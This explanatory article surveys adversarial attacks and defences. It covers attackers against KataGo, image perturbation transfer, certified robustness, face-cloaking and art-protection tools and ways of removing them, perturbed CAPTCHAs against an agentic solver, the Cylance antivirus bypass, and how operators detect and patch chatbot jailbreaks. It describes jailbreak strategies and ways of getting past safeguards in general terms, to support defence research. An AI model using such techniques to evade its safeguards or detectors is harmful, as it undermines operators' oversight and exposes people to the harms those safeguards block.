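Whether the new attack took more compute than the defence depends on what counts as part of the defence. The attacker with an 81% win rate at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days to train, just under 5% of the 28,296 that Tseng and colleagues count for the final KataGo. But 21,681 of those went into teaching the original KataGo to play Go. The nine rounds of defence took only 282 GPU-days, so the new attack took five times as much compute. The attackers that KataGo trained against, including the original one, took another 6,332 GPU-days. If those count as part of the defence, the new attack took only about a fifth as much compute as the defence.

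In the nine rounds, training an attacker took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist it. A defender who can copy attacks from real opponents therefore needs less compute than the attacker, but has to lose some games first. To prepare for attacks that nobody has used yet, the defender must also spend compute on finding them.

It isn't clear that new attacks take more compute with each round. Against the official KataGo networks, the ring attackers' total training was 10%, 13%, 13% and then 9% of KataGo's. The last attacker needed only 293 GPU-days beyond those already used to train an earlier one. In the nine-round experiment, the only new attacker that won often at 4,096 visits had taken 7,337 GPU-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original attack on the undefended network. That suggests the defence roughly tripled the compute an attack needs, but a better search might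 find an attack that needs less. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the original beat the final version in 66% of games with 4,096 visits each.

There is some evidence that retraining leaves fewer attacks that work. The December 2023 ring attacker built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had few alternatives. Their Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to copy this attack at 512 visits. However, he beat the same network with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, so easier attacks remained.

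Whether adapting exposes the attacker depends on where they practise. Anyone can download KataGo and train against it in private. An attacker who has to practise on a live service must send it many related inputs, which the operator could look for. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep track of earlier inputs and update the system while the attacker is still learning. Some attacks are also easy to recognise. Passing for the first few moves of a game of Go is very odd, so a defender could treat it as a sign of the attack. But Tseng and colleagues point out that this attack depended partly on a KataGo setting, and they expect that with a different setting their program would have learned another ring attack.

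### Robust models can help attackers

An attacker who can't obtain the target model may compute perturbations on a substitute and hope they transfer to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether adversarially trained image networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones. It used four small networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, to perturb 2,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels out of 255, then tested the pictures on eight larger networks, also in both versions. The table shows how many pictures the larger networks classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

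| Training of the substitute | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Perturbations from the adversarially trained substitutes did more damage to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues argue that this happens because adversarial training produces similar features in different networks. A perturbation has to change these features to fool a network that relies on them, so it also affects other networks that rely on them.

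The comparison between substitutes is fair because the targets are the same in each column, but the comparison between columns is less reliable. Awad and colleagues infer from the second comparison that adversarially trained networks are especially vulnerable to one another. However, adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and the 13.2% also reflects any errors those networks would have made without an attack.

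In earlier work, perturbations from an adversarially trained Inception v3 transferred less well than usual, probably because one-step training had masked the network's gradient. Awad and colleagues trained their networks by repeating the attack several times on each batch, and computed the perturbations with a stronger attack.

A developer who publishes a robust model may therefore protect its users while giving attackers a better tool against other systems. Awad and colleagues propose that robustness tests also measure how well perturbations computed on a model transfer to other models.

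### Guarantees against every attack within a limit

A successful attack shows how badly a defence can fail, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given input. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented.

Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain such a proof. The defender replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label at the last layer is above the highest possible score for any other label, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction.

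The ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation treats values as independent. If one neuron passes the value a to two later neurons whose outputs cancel out, the true result is 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up in deep networks, so the defender has to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow. The method also takes too much time and memory for many large networks.

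Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. If the attacker shifts the picture slightly, most of the noisy copies could equally well have come from the original, so the vote can't change much. Let p₁ be a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. No perturbation with an L2 size below

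r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. Because the defender estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and shares of 90% and 10%, r is 0.32. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, this allows a change of about 1.5 levels out of 255 to every value. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74, far outside the guarantee. More noise can increase r, but it also makes the noisy pictures harder to classify.

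Text filters can sometimes offer a simpler guarantee. If a filter replaces each look-alike character on a fixed list with the standard character it resembles before classifying a message, the message gets the same label whichever of those look-alikes the spammer uses. The guarantee no longer holds if the spammer uses a look-alike that isn't on the list.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that users may mistake such guarantees for security. A certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same label, which may be wrong. A classifier that called every picture a cat would get a certificate for every picture. An attacked picture can also get a certificate if the attacker has moved it well into the region that the model assigns to the wrong label.

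This objection matters most when the defender doesn't know how large the attacker's changes can be. Suppose no attacker can change a picture by more than 0.3, and the picture that arrives has a certificate of 0.32. The original is within 0.32 of it, so the two must have the same label. That label may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error. If the attacker may have made a change of 2, the original could have a different label despite the certificate.

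The limit on size also leaves out other kinds of change. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover small rotations or shifts of a picture and don't cover backdoors. They add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which nearby pictures are not worth trying. They therefore recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model.

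## What happens when perturbations are used for protection?

Someone who doesn't want a face-recognition company to identify them can add a faint perturbation to their photos before posting them. An artist can do the same to paintings to stop an image generator from copying their style. A website can perturb the picture puzzles that keep out automated programs. In each case, whoever runs the model then studies the perturbation and retrains the model. Researchers don't agree on which side to call the attacker. Some studies use the word for the person who perturbs a photo, while others call a website that perturbs its puzzles the defender.

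Once a company has copied a photo, it can try every later model on it, so the perturbation has to keep working, unlike one in a spam message, which only has to get past today's filter. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone develops a model that resists the perturbation. The chance that the photo is still protected after n years is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33% after five years and 11% after ten. The person in the photo can't improve these odds, because they can no longer change the company's copy.

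### Cloaking photos of faces

Fawkes (released in 2020) and LowKey (2021) are free tools that perturb photos of faces before a company collects them as examples of what a person looks like. The picture the company later tries to identify, perhaps from a security camera, is unaltered. Researchers call this approach data poisoning because the perturbation is in the data the system learns from.

A typical face-recognition system uses a network g to convert each photo x into a list of numbers. To identify a new photo, it finds the stored photo x′ with the smallest distance

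‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂

and returns the name attached to it. The tools change a person's stored photos so that their lists of numbers are far from the usual ones for that face. A new, unaltered photo of the person then has no close match under their own name, and the system is likely to return someone else's.

*Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% success against face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021) objects that these tests used a collection of only 50 images. It also argues that a tool should keep the person out of the system's 50 best matches, since an investigator can look through a list of candidates.

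In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, they cloaked all the stored photos of one celebrity and measured how often the system failed to recognise that person's other photos. With a standard network called WebFace, the error rate was 55–77%, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people with uncloaked photos.

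### Adapting to the tool

A company that wants to defeat a cloaking tool can download it like anyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran photos of 265 other celebrities through the tools, without needing to know how the tools worked. They then fine-tuned WebFace to give the original and cloaked versions the same name. This took 500 training steps of 32 photos each. Afterwards, the error rate for people with cloaked photos was no higher than for the average person.

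This is easier than adversarial training against PGD, because the cloaked photos stay the same while the network changes.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It caught 99.8% of cloaked photos and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary ones. If cloaked photos are rare, most of the photos it flags will be ordinary ones, but the company can discard everything flagged and lose only about 0.2% of its ordinary photos. It can then rely on any unaltered photos of the people who used cloaking. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that detection could itself harm users, for example if police took an interest in people who cloak their photos.

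A detector trained on one tool sometimes works on another. The one trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of LowKey photos, but the one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of Fawkes photos.

### Waiting for a better model

A company may not need to know that the protection tools exist to defeat them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a trainer "oblivious" if it just waits for better face-recognition models and applies them to photos it already has.

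The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the network its developers used to compute the perturbations. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, raised the error rate to 100% for a newer network, Celeb1M, and worked against several others, but it failed against MagFace, a method published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

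The CLIP result is weaker evidence for waiting than it appears. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so the result shows that LowKey failed against an unfamiliar kind of network, not that a later discovery defeated it. The result also depended on which version of CLIP was used. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on faces in the usual way, it recognised more than 95% of ordinary photos but lost most of its resistance to the tools. They restored the resistance by averaging its parameters with those of the original CLIP. The averaged version had an error rate of 16% under LowKey and 8% on ordinary photos. A trainer who had never heard of LowKey might have kept the first version because it was more accurate on ordinary photos.

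The trainer can use both networks, however. In one arrangement, the system runs its most accurate network first and the more robust one only when the first finds no close match. This kept accuracy on ordinary photos at least as high as MagFace's, and fewer than 2% of those photos needed both networks.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also used ImageNet photographs to test whether perturbations lose their effect over time. They computed perturbations of up to 16 levels out of 255 against four networks available in 2015, then tried them on later networks. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the perturbed pictures correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly. Accuracy did not rise steadily, since a network from 2018 reached 49% and one from 2019 reached 26%. The perturbations still reduced the 2020 network's accuracy, which was 83% on clean pictures.

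### Why an update doesn't restore protection

After the first version of Fawkes failed, its users could switch to version 1.0 for new photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this by cloaking half of a person's photos with each version. Celeb1M's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when version 1.0 had cloaked every photo.

The distance formula explains the large difference, because the system needs only one stored photo close to the new one, and the old version of Fawkes left half of the stored photos close enough. One photo that the person forgot to cloak, or that a friend posted, can have the same effect. In another test, a single unaltered photo was enough to defeat the tools.

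Even a perfect cloaking tool would come too late for most adults. A company can use only photos posted before the first such tools appeared, and these remain useful for years because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race between cloaking tools and face recognition models, and that people need laws against intrusive face recognition instead.

Their experiments simplify the problem in ways that favour each side. The photo collections were tidy and only one person at a time used a tool, which helps the company. But the photos were already cropped and aligned, which helps the tools because their changes to the photos didn't have to survive unknown processing. The researchers also counted a person as protected if the system's first guess was wrong, even if the right name came second.

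### Protecting an artist's style

Someone can imitate an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that perturbs artworks so that a generator trained on them learns a different style. In a survey for the project, 92% of artists considered the perturbations small.

Nightshade, from the same group as Glaze, is more aggressive. According to the University of Cambridge, Glaze makes it harder for a model to extract an artist's style, while Nightshade corrupts the model by teaching it to associate the style with unrelated concepts. People have downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

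Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures and, separately, on unprotected pictures as a baseline. Five paid annotators compared each pair of generated pictures, judging in separate studies which looked better and which was closer to the artist's style.

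The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the imitation made from protected pictures. A rate of 50% would mean the tool had no effect, and a rate near 0% would mean it worked almost every time.

Glaze was less effective than expected even when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to get around it. Imitation had a success rate of 30%, whereas figures from Glaze's original evaluation imply at most 10%. This is probably because Hönig and colleagues used a different fine-tuning program, which was already popular and not designed to defeat Glaze. Artists cannot control which program an imitator uses.

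They then processed the protected pictures with ordinary image-editing and image-generation software before fine-tuning. The best method had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three protection tools. Most of the software was available before the tools, so an imitator could have used it from the start.

Hönig and colleagues also let the imitator try four methods for each picture and keep the best, which raised the success rate to 50% or more. This score is hard to interpret because the annotators' votes also decided which method was best. If four methods each had a true success rate of 42% and the five votes on each picture were independent, choosing the method with the most votes would produce an apparent success rate of about 64%.

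The tools protected some artists much better than others, but often because the generator imitated the better-protected artists badly even from unprotected pictures. Artists cannot check in advance how well a tool will protect their work. Hönig and colleagues had hoped to use artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the tools' weaknesses. The researchers argue that the opinions of non-artists still matter, because non-artists may buy the imitations.

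### Recognising protected pictures

Artists need access to protection tools, so a company can also get them and produce as many protected pictures as it needs. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pictures to train a system that detects perturbed pictures, estimates the perturbation and removes it. The system detected 99.98% of pictures protected with Nightshade and flagged no unprotected ones. The researchers also report that one trained model can recognise pictures protected with several different tools.

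*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed as suppressing a picture's content and amplifying its regular patterns. Isolating the perturbation from the scene also helped researchers who tried to identify attack algorithms. Glaze and Nightshade compute a different perturbation for each picture, so LightShed must have learned what their outputs have in common. Its high detection rate doesn't measure how completely it restores the pictures, which is harder.

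Foerster and colleagues say they intended the work as a call for better tools, not as an attack on existing ones. According to LightShed's project page, they share the code only for research and only with people who request it by email.

### The tool makers' replies

Glaze's developers have answered several of these attacks. When an earlier project, IMPRESS, claimed to remove Glaze's perturbations, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that it had little effect for artists whose styles the generator had not already learned well. Hönig and colleagues' best method did not have this limitation. Its success rate was 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones, whose work was unlikely to feature much in the generator's original training data.

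In reply to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's developers wrote that most artists understand this is "an ongoing battle" and will update their tools and protect their pictures again as needed. They said the result would probably not be perfect. They also released version 2.1, changed to resist the new attack. Version 2.0, released after Hönig and colleagues had finished their user study, had not stopped it.

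Artists can replace the pictures on their own websites with newly protected ones, but not the copies in an imitator's folder or an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues point out that an imitator benefits a lot from older pictures with weak or no protection, so updated protection helps new artists and new styles most. Hönig and colleagues also worry that a tool that seems safe may encourage artists to publish work they would otherwise keep offline.

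### Is it enough to raise the cost?

A protection tool may still be worthwhile if it makes copying more expensive. *Nightshade* (2023) makes this argument about companies that collect pictures from the web without permission. A small number of poisoned pictures can be enough to damage what a model learns about a concept, so such a company has to check its whole collection, which may contain billions of pictures. If it detects and discards the poisoned ones, the artist still gets what they wanted, because the company hasn't trained on their work.

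The computing time needed to check pictures for poison may not deter people much from using them. If a detector took a hundredth of a second per picture, a single processor would need about 116 days to check a billion pictures, and a hundred processors would need about 28 hours. A detector that missed 0.02% of poisoned pictures would let through 200 of every million. Those 200 might do damage if they all targeted the same concept, but probably not if they were spread over thousands of concepts.

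LightShed also weakens the idea of a do-not-train filter, because a company that can remove the perturbation doesn't need to discard the picture. A company would still discard it if it wanted to avoid the risk of imperfect restoration, or to respect the perturbation as the artist's request not to train on the picture.

The argument from scale doesn't apply when someone wants to copy a particular artist's style. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures per artist, few enough for an imitator to spend time on each one. *Nightshade* describes tools like Glaze and Mist as insufficient for deterring mass collection, so each tool has to be judged against the kind of copying it was meant to prevent.

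### Perturbing a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test websites use to tell people from automated programs. In one common version, the visitor sees a grid of nine pictures and has to click all those that contain, say, a bus. Unlike an artist, the website can change its perturbations at any time, because it shows visitors new pictures.

In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) studied a solver that combines a small image classifier, which takes about 4 milliseconds per picture, with a vision-language model, a larger model that can answer questions about images and takes about 225 milliseconds. The solver uses the larger model when the classifier is unsure. It keeps the larger model's answers as labels for retraining the classifier, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

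In their experiments, the website's operator knows which classifier the solver uses because the classifier's developers published it. PGD perturbations limited to 4 levels out of 255 reduced that classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to zero. The larger model's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because the operator had not computed the perturbations against it. The solver could therefore still use the larger model to label most of the perturbed pictures correctly.

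Salman and Bicakci retrained the classifier on different numbers of these pictures, together with clean versions. For comparison, they also retrained it with perfectly correct labels. The table shows the retrained classifier's accuracy on other pictures with perturbations computed before the retraining.

| Perturbed pictures in training | Labels from the larger model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
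| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| 4,498 | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% |

Most of the recovery came from the first 1,794 pictures, about 200 puzzles' worth. Retraining on six times as many pictures added only 8 percentage points with the larger model's labels. Retraining on 10,790 pictures also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 83.0% to 73.1% with the larger model's labels and to 77.7% with correct ones.

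### Twelve rounds of new perturbations

Those tests used a fixed set of perturbations. Salman and Bicakci then simulated a year in which the website computed new perturbations each month and the solver retrained on them. The website kept its own copy of the classifier and retrained it in the same way, to compute perturbations against an up-to-date version. The website had the solver's starting network, training data and procedure, but not the labels that the larger model assigned.

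They varied whether the website also had access to the order in which the solver trained on its pictures. The table shows the classifier's average accuracy on each month's perturbed pictures, before and after it retrained on them.

| Source of labels | Order of training pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Same as the website's copy | 28.4% | 60.1% |
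| Correct labels | Different | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Larger model | Same as the website's copy | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Larger model | Different | 58.9% | 62.3% |

The solver's classifier recovered in every version, so new perturbations gave the website only a temporary advantage. That advantage was larger when the website could reproduce the classifier more closely. With correct labels and the same training order, the website's copy was almost identical to the solver's classifier, and the monthly attacks did the most damage. Changing only the training order raised the classifier's accuracy before retraining by 24.5 percentage points.

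A perturbation transfers well when the gradients of the two networks point in similar directions. Let c be the cosine similarity between them. If the website moves a picture a short distance s along its own copy's gradient, the loss of the solver's classifier rises by approximately

c · s · ‖∇ₓL‖

where the gradient is that of the solver's classifier. When c is 1, the website's step is as harmful as a step of that length can be. When c is near 0, it does hardly any harm. In the final round, c was 0.42 for the classifier with correct labels and the same training order, but 0.07 when the order was different. PGD takes many steps and uses the gradient's signs, so the formula explains the direction of the effect and not the exact accuracies.

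Incorrect labels had a similar effect. The larger model labelled about 70% of the perturbed training pictures correctly, and its mistakes made the solver's classifier develop differently from the website's copy. With these labels and the same training order, c was 0.02. This is why a model with many errors protected the classifier as well as perfect labels did, but its mistakes reduced accuracy on clean pictures by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

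The simulated website adapts to the classifier but not to the rest of the solver, because Salman and Bicakci assume its operators don't know that the solver contains a larger model. If they did know, they could compute perturbations against both models, which might spoil the labels that the recovery depends on. They could also attack many copies trained in different orders, instead of relying on one. The results show that the solver can recover from repeated attacks on its weaker part, but not how it would perform against an attack on the whole system.

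These accuracies also don't measure what share of puzzles the solver would pass. Salman and Bicakci tested the perturbations on individual pictures, and the classifier had to assign each one to one of many categories. In a real puzzle, it only has to decide whether a picture contains the requested object, which is easier, but it has to do so for nine pictures. The solver passed all 100 sessions on Google's live demonstration page, but those puzzles did not contain the perturbations from the experiment.

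### Who can update, how often and at what cost?

The cases differ most in what the person or website can do after the machine's operator has responded:

| | Photos of faces | Artworks | CAPTCHA pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds the perturbation | The person in the photo | The artist | The website |
| When they can change it | Before someone copies the photo | Before someone copies the picture | With every new puzzle |
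| How the operator responds | Trains on the tool's output, or waits for a better model | Cleans the pictures before training | Retrains on puzzles it has seen |
| Effort in the experiments | 500 training steps | Existing software | About 200 puzzles for most of the recovery |

A company that defeats a face-cloaking tool once can use every photo the tool has ever protected for facial recognition. A CAPTCHA solver, by contrast, has to keep retraining because the website can change its perturbations the next day. The solver may be unreliable until it is retrained, and even a short interruption can help a website that is trying to stop mass automated sign-ups.

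The website can also tell whether its change had any effect from how many visitors fail the puzzles. But someone who cloaks a photo usually never finds out whether the cloaking worked, because they can't access the company's model.

Protection also has drawbacks for those who use it. Someone who cloaks their photos has to cloak every one, including the ones friends post. An artist has to accept some loss of quality in every published picture. A website has to run an attack algorithm on each puzzle picture, but can do so automatically.

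Giving each user's perturbations a secret random component would make retraining harder, because a model trained to resist one person's perturbations would not resist another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that existing tools don't do this and that nobody yet knows how to design one that does. Even then, a company could wait for a model that the perturbations don't affect.

The order of moves is better for someone who changes their appearance in front of the camera, for instance with specially designed glasses, because the company has to choose its model before it sees the new picture. The person can also try a different disguise next time.

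## How do deployed systems respond to new attacks?

The operator of a chatbot or a malware detector can change its defences while people are using it, as a website can change its CAPTCHA puzzles. After a new attack appears, the operator usually goes through six steps:

1. Notice the attack. The first sign may be a user's complaint, a report from an outside researcher or something odd in the logs.
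2. Collect samples of the inputs that got through.
3. Generate variants. A single sample shows only one form of the attack, so the operator makes others that the attacker could easily switch to.
4. Update the filter or the model. Changing a filter is usually quicker, because retraining a large model takes a lot of time and computation.
5. Check harmless traffic. The operator runs the new version on ordinary inputs and counts how many more it blocks.
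6. Release the update and monitor the results. If the attacker has changed the attack, the cycle starts again.

A new attack may do its damage before the operator notices it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a chatbot's operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. Chatbots often show their answers word by word as the model produces them, and a careful check may be too slow or expensive to run first. Outsiders can help operators notice attacks. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests, and to report any that are already public. Anthropic also lists offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response among its safeguards.

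### How many attacks succeed before the fix?

If attacks arrive at a steady rate and the update stops them completely, then

successes = attempts per day × success rate × days until the update

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and 60% succeed, a response time of three days would result in 1,800 successful attacks. Responding in a day and a half would reduce that to 900.

A quick response matters even more if news of the attack is spreading. Suppose 60% of attempts succeed, and there are 1,000 attempts on the first day, 2,000 on the second and 4,000 on the third. An operator who takes three days to respond allows 4,200 successes, while one who takes two days allows 1,800. The quality of the update matters too. If it reduces the success rate to 4% and attempts stay at 1,000 a day, 40 attacks a day still succeed, adding up to another 1,800 after 45 days.

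These sums make sense for spam, where each success does little harm, but they offer little reassurance if one success could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a weapon capable of killing thousands. At a 60% success rate, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. With 1,000 attempts a day, five attempts take about seven minutes, so an operator who responds after a day and a half or three days is far too late.

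Response time matters if very few attempts could lead to catastrophe. If only one in 100,000 comes from someone who could cause one, the chance that such an attempt succeeds over three days is about 1.8%, and halving the response time reduces it to 0.9%. Whether that is low enough depends on the size of the catastrophe. Peng and colleagues add that a rapid response is more useful if the attacker needs a long series of exchanges to do serious harm, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on milder requests first, which gives the operator a chance to notice it.

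### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. They found that adding a particular set of text strings to a malicious file usually made the product classify it as harmless. The strings didn't affect what the program did, and the same ones worked on many different files.

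Estimates of its success rate vary. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' claim that it worked on all ten of the top malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek reports over 83% for the 384 files. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the attack succeeded 50% of the time in the vendor's own tests. The centre, which publishes warnings about software flaws, considered the attack easy at either rate.

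Skylight withheld some details but gave the vendor no time to prepare a fix before the announcement. The vendor had a patch three days later. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and described three changes. It added checks for tampering to the program that extracts a file's features, the measurable properties that the model uses. It changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

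A simplified example shows why limiting a feature's weight helps. Suppose a file's malicious code adds 8 points to its danger score and the extra strings subtract 12. The total is −4, and the detector accepts the file. If strings can subtract no more than 5 points, the total is 3, and the detector blocks it. The limit works for any list of strings, not just the one the researchers used. But the attacker may also be able to lower the score by manipulating other features.

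The CERT Coordination Center thought the patch would stop the original strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from attacks on image classifiers and other systems, and knew of no public evidence on whether program files are equally easy to manipulate.

BlackBerry then asked a testing company, SE Labs, to try the original technique and some others on the updated product. In September, BlackBerry reported that the product had detected every altered file. This is good evidence that the update covered more than one list of strings, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who studied the new model as closely as Skylight studied the old one. BlackBerry's announcement doesn't give the number of files tested or the false-positive rate.

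### Learning from one jailbreak

Peng and colleagues tested whether an operator can block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a single example. They protected three language models with a guard, a separate model that checks each prompt before the main model receives it. They attacked the models with six jailbreak strategies. Some hid a harmful request inside another task or a code, while others led up to it over several messages.

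The operator's main tool is what they call proliferation. A language model receives an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy for a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each strategy in this way and supplied them, with harmless prompts, to five defences:

| Defence | How it uses the jailbreaks and their variants |
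|---|---|
| Regex | A language model writes regular expressions that match them |
| Guard Fine-tuning | The operator trains the guard on them and on harmless prompts |
| Embedding | A linear classifier learns to separate them from harmless prompts, using a numerical summary of each text |
| Guard Few-shot | The guard sees the five that are most similar to each new prompt |
| Defense Prompt | A language model writes a reminder of the rules, which the system adds to similar prompts |

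They tested each defence on the same strategies with new harmful requests, and on altered versions of those strategies, such as one that used a different code. Guard Fine-tuning worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate, averaged across the models, by a factor of more than 240 on the original strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones. If the same factors applied to the 600 successes a day in the exposure example, fewer than 3 a day would remain for the original attack and fewer than 40 for an altered one.

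The variants accounted for much of this. When the operator trained the guard only on the observed jailbreaks, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%. Training with 1,000 variants per strategy lowered it to about 1.3%, even though many of the variants were poor imitations. Using a more capable model to write the variants reduced the success rate by up to about 40%, although the improvement was uneven from model to model.

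Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies themselves, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated guard. The factor of 15 therefore measures how well protection carries over to a modest change in the attack. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the operator responds might design attacks to exploit that response.

### Regular expressions or a trained classifier?

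The regular expressions did almost as well as the trained guard on the original strategies. After a single example of each strategy, both reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 15. On altered versions, the regular expressions lost much more of their effect than the guard did. A jailbreak that switches to another code may share almost no characters with the examples, so an expression written to match those characters will not match it. The guard can also learn from the prompt's meaning or general form.

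A language model had up to five tries to write each expression. After each failure, a program reported to the model whether the expression had missed the jailbreak, matched a harmless prompt or taken too long to run. These checks remove obvious mistakes, but false alarms can still add up when the system blocks every prompt that matches at least one of thousands of expressions.

All five defences made the system refuse more of the harmless prompts that Peng and colleagues took from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Guard Fine-tuning caused the smallest increase. The researchers had adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged, and they note that some of its advantage may come from training on WildChat prompts, which the original guard had probably not been trained on. An operator whose users ask different kinds of questions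 could see more false alarms.

An operator can read a regular expression, see why it blocked a prompt and delete it if it causes trouble. That makes regular expressions suitable for the first hours of an attack, while the operator is still training and testing a new guard.

### Keeping a detector up to date

*Rapid Response* covers a single update, whereas *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracks a detector over many months. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

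One jailbreak detector was retrained every week on its own predictions. New prompts that it classified as jailbreaks were added to the training data with that label, without anyone checking it. Over the whole study period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the same detector without retraining. Retraining with correct labels also gave 99.7%.

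Retraining a detector on its own predicted labels works while each new jailbreak resembles an earlier one closely enough for the detector to label it correctly. Otherwise the detector trains on its own mistakes. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, weekly retraining on predicted labels caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while retraining on correct labels caught 99.8%. Monthly retraining on predicted labels caught 95.6%, no better than not retraining at all.

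The data may also make self-training look easier than it is. Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by combining 76 published prompts with different harmful requests. They used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate how popular each prompt was on a given day. Once the detector had learned to recognise one of the 76 prompts, most later jailbreaks that used that prompt were easy to catch. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or design prompts to avoid it.

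Wholly new attacks were much harder to detect. The self-trained detector caught only 10% of successful jailbreaks from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG, two programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports similar results for an existing guard, which caught 50%, 20% and 12% of three unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt. It then combines the rest with each of ten other harmful requests, which cover different kinds of harm, and gives the new prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts.

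Detecting half of the successful attempts may be enough to discover a new attack, because the operator has to notice it only once. If each successful attempt has an independent 51% chance of being detected, the chance of missing ten in a row is about 0.08%. But the detections may not be independent. The system failed mostly when it couldn't separate the request from surrounding nonsense, so an attack that always has this form could escape repeatedly. Because the system has a false-positive rate of 1%, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find leads for human analysts.

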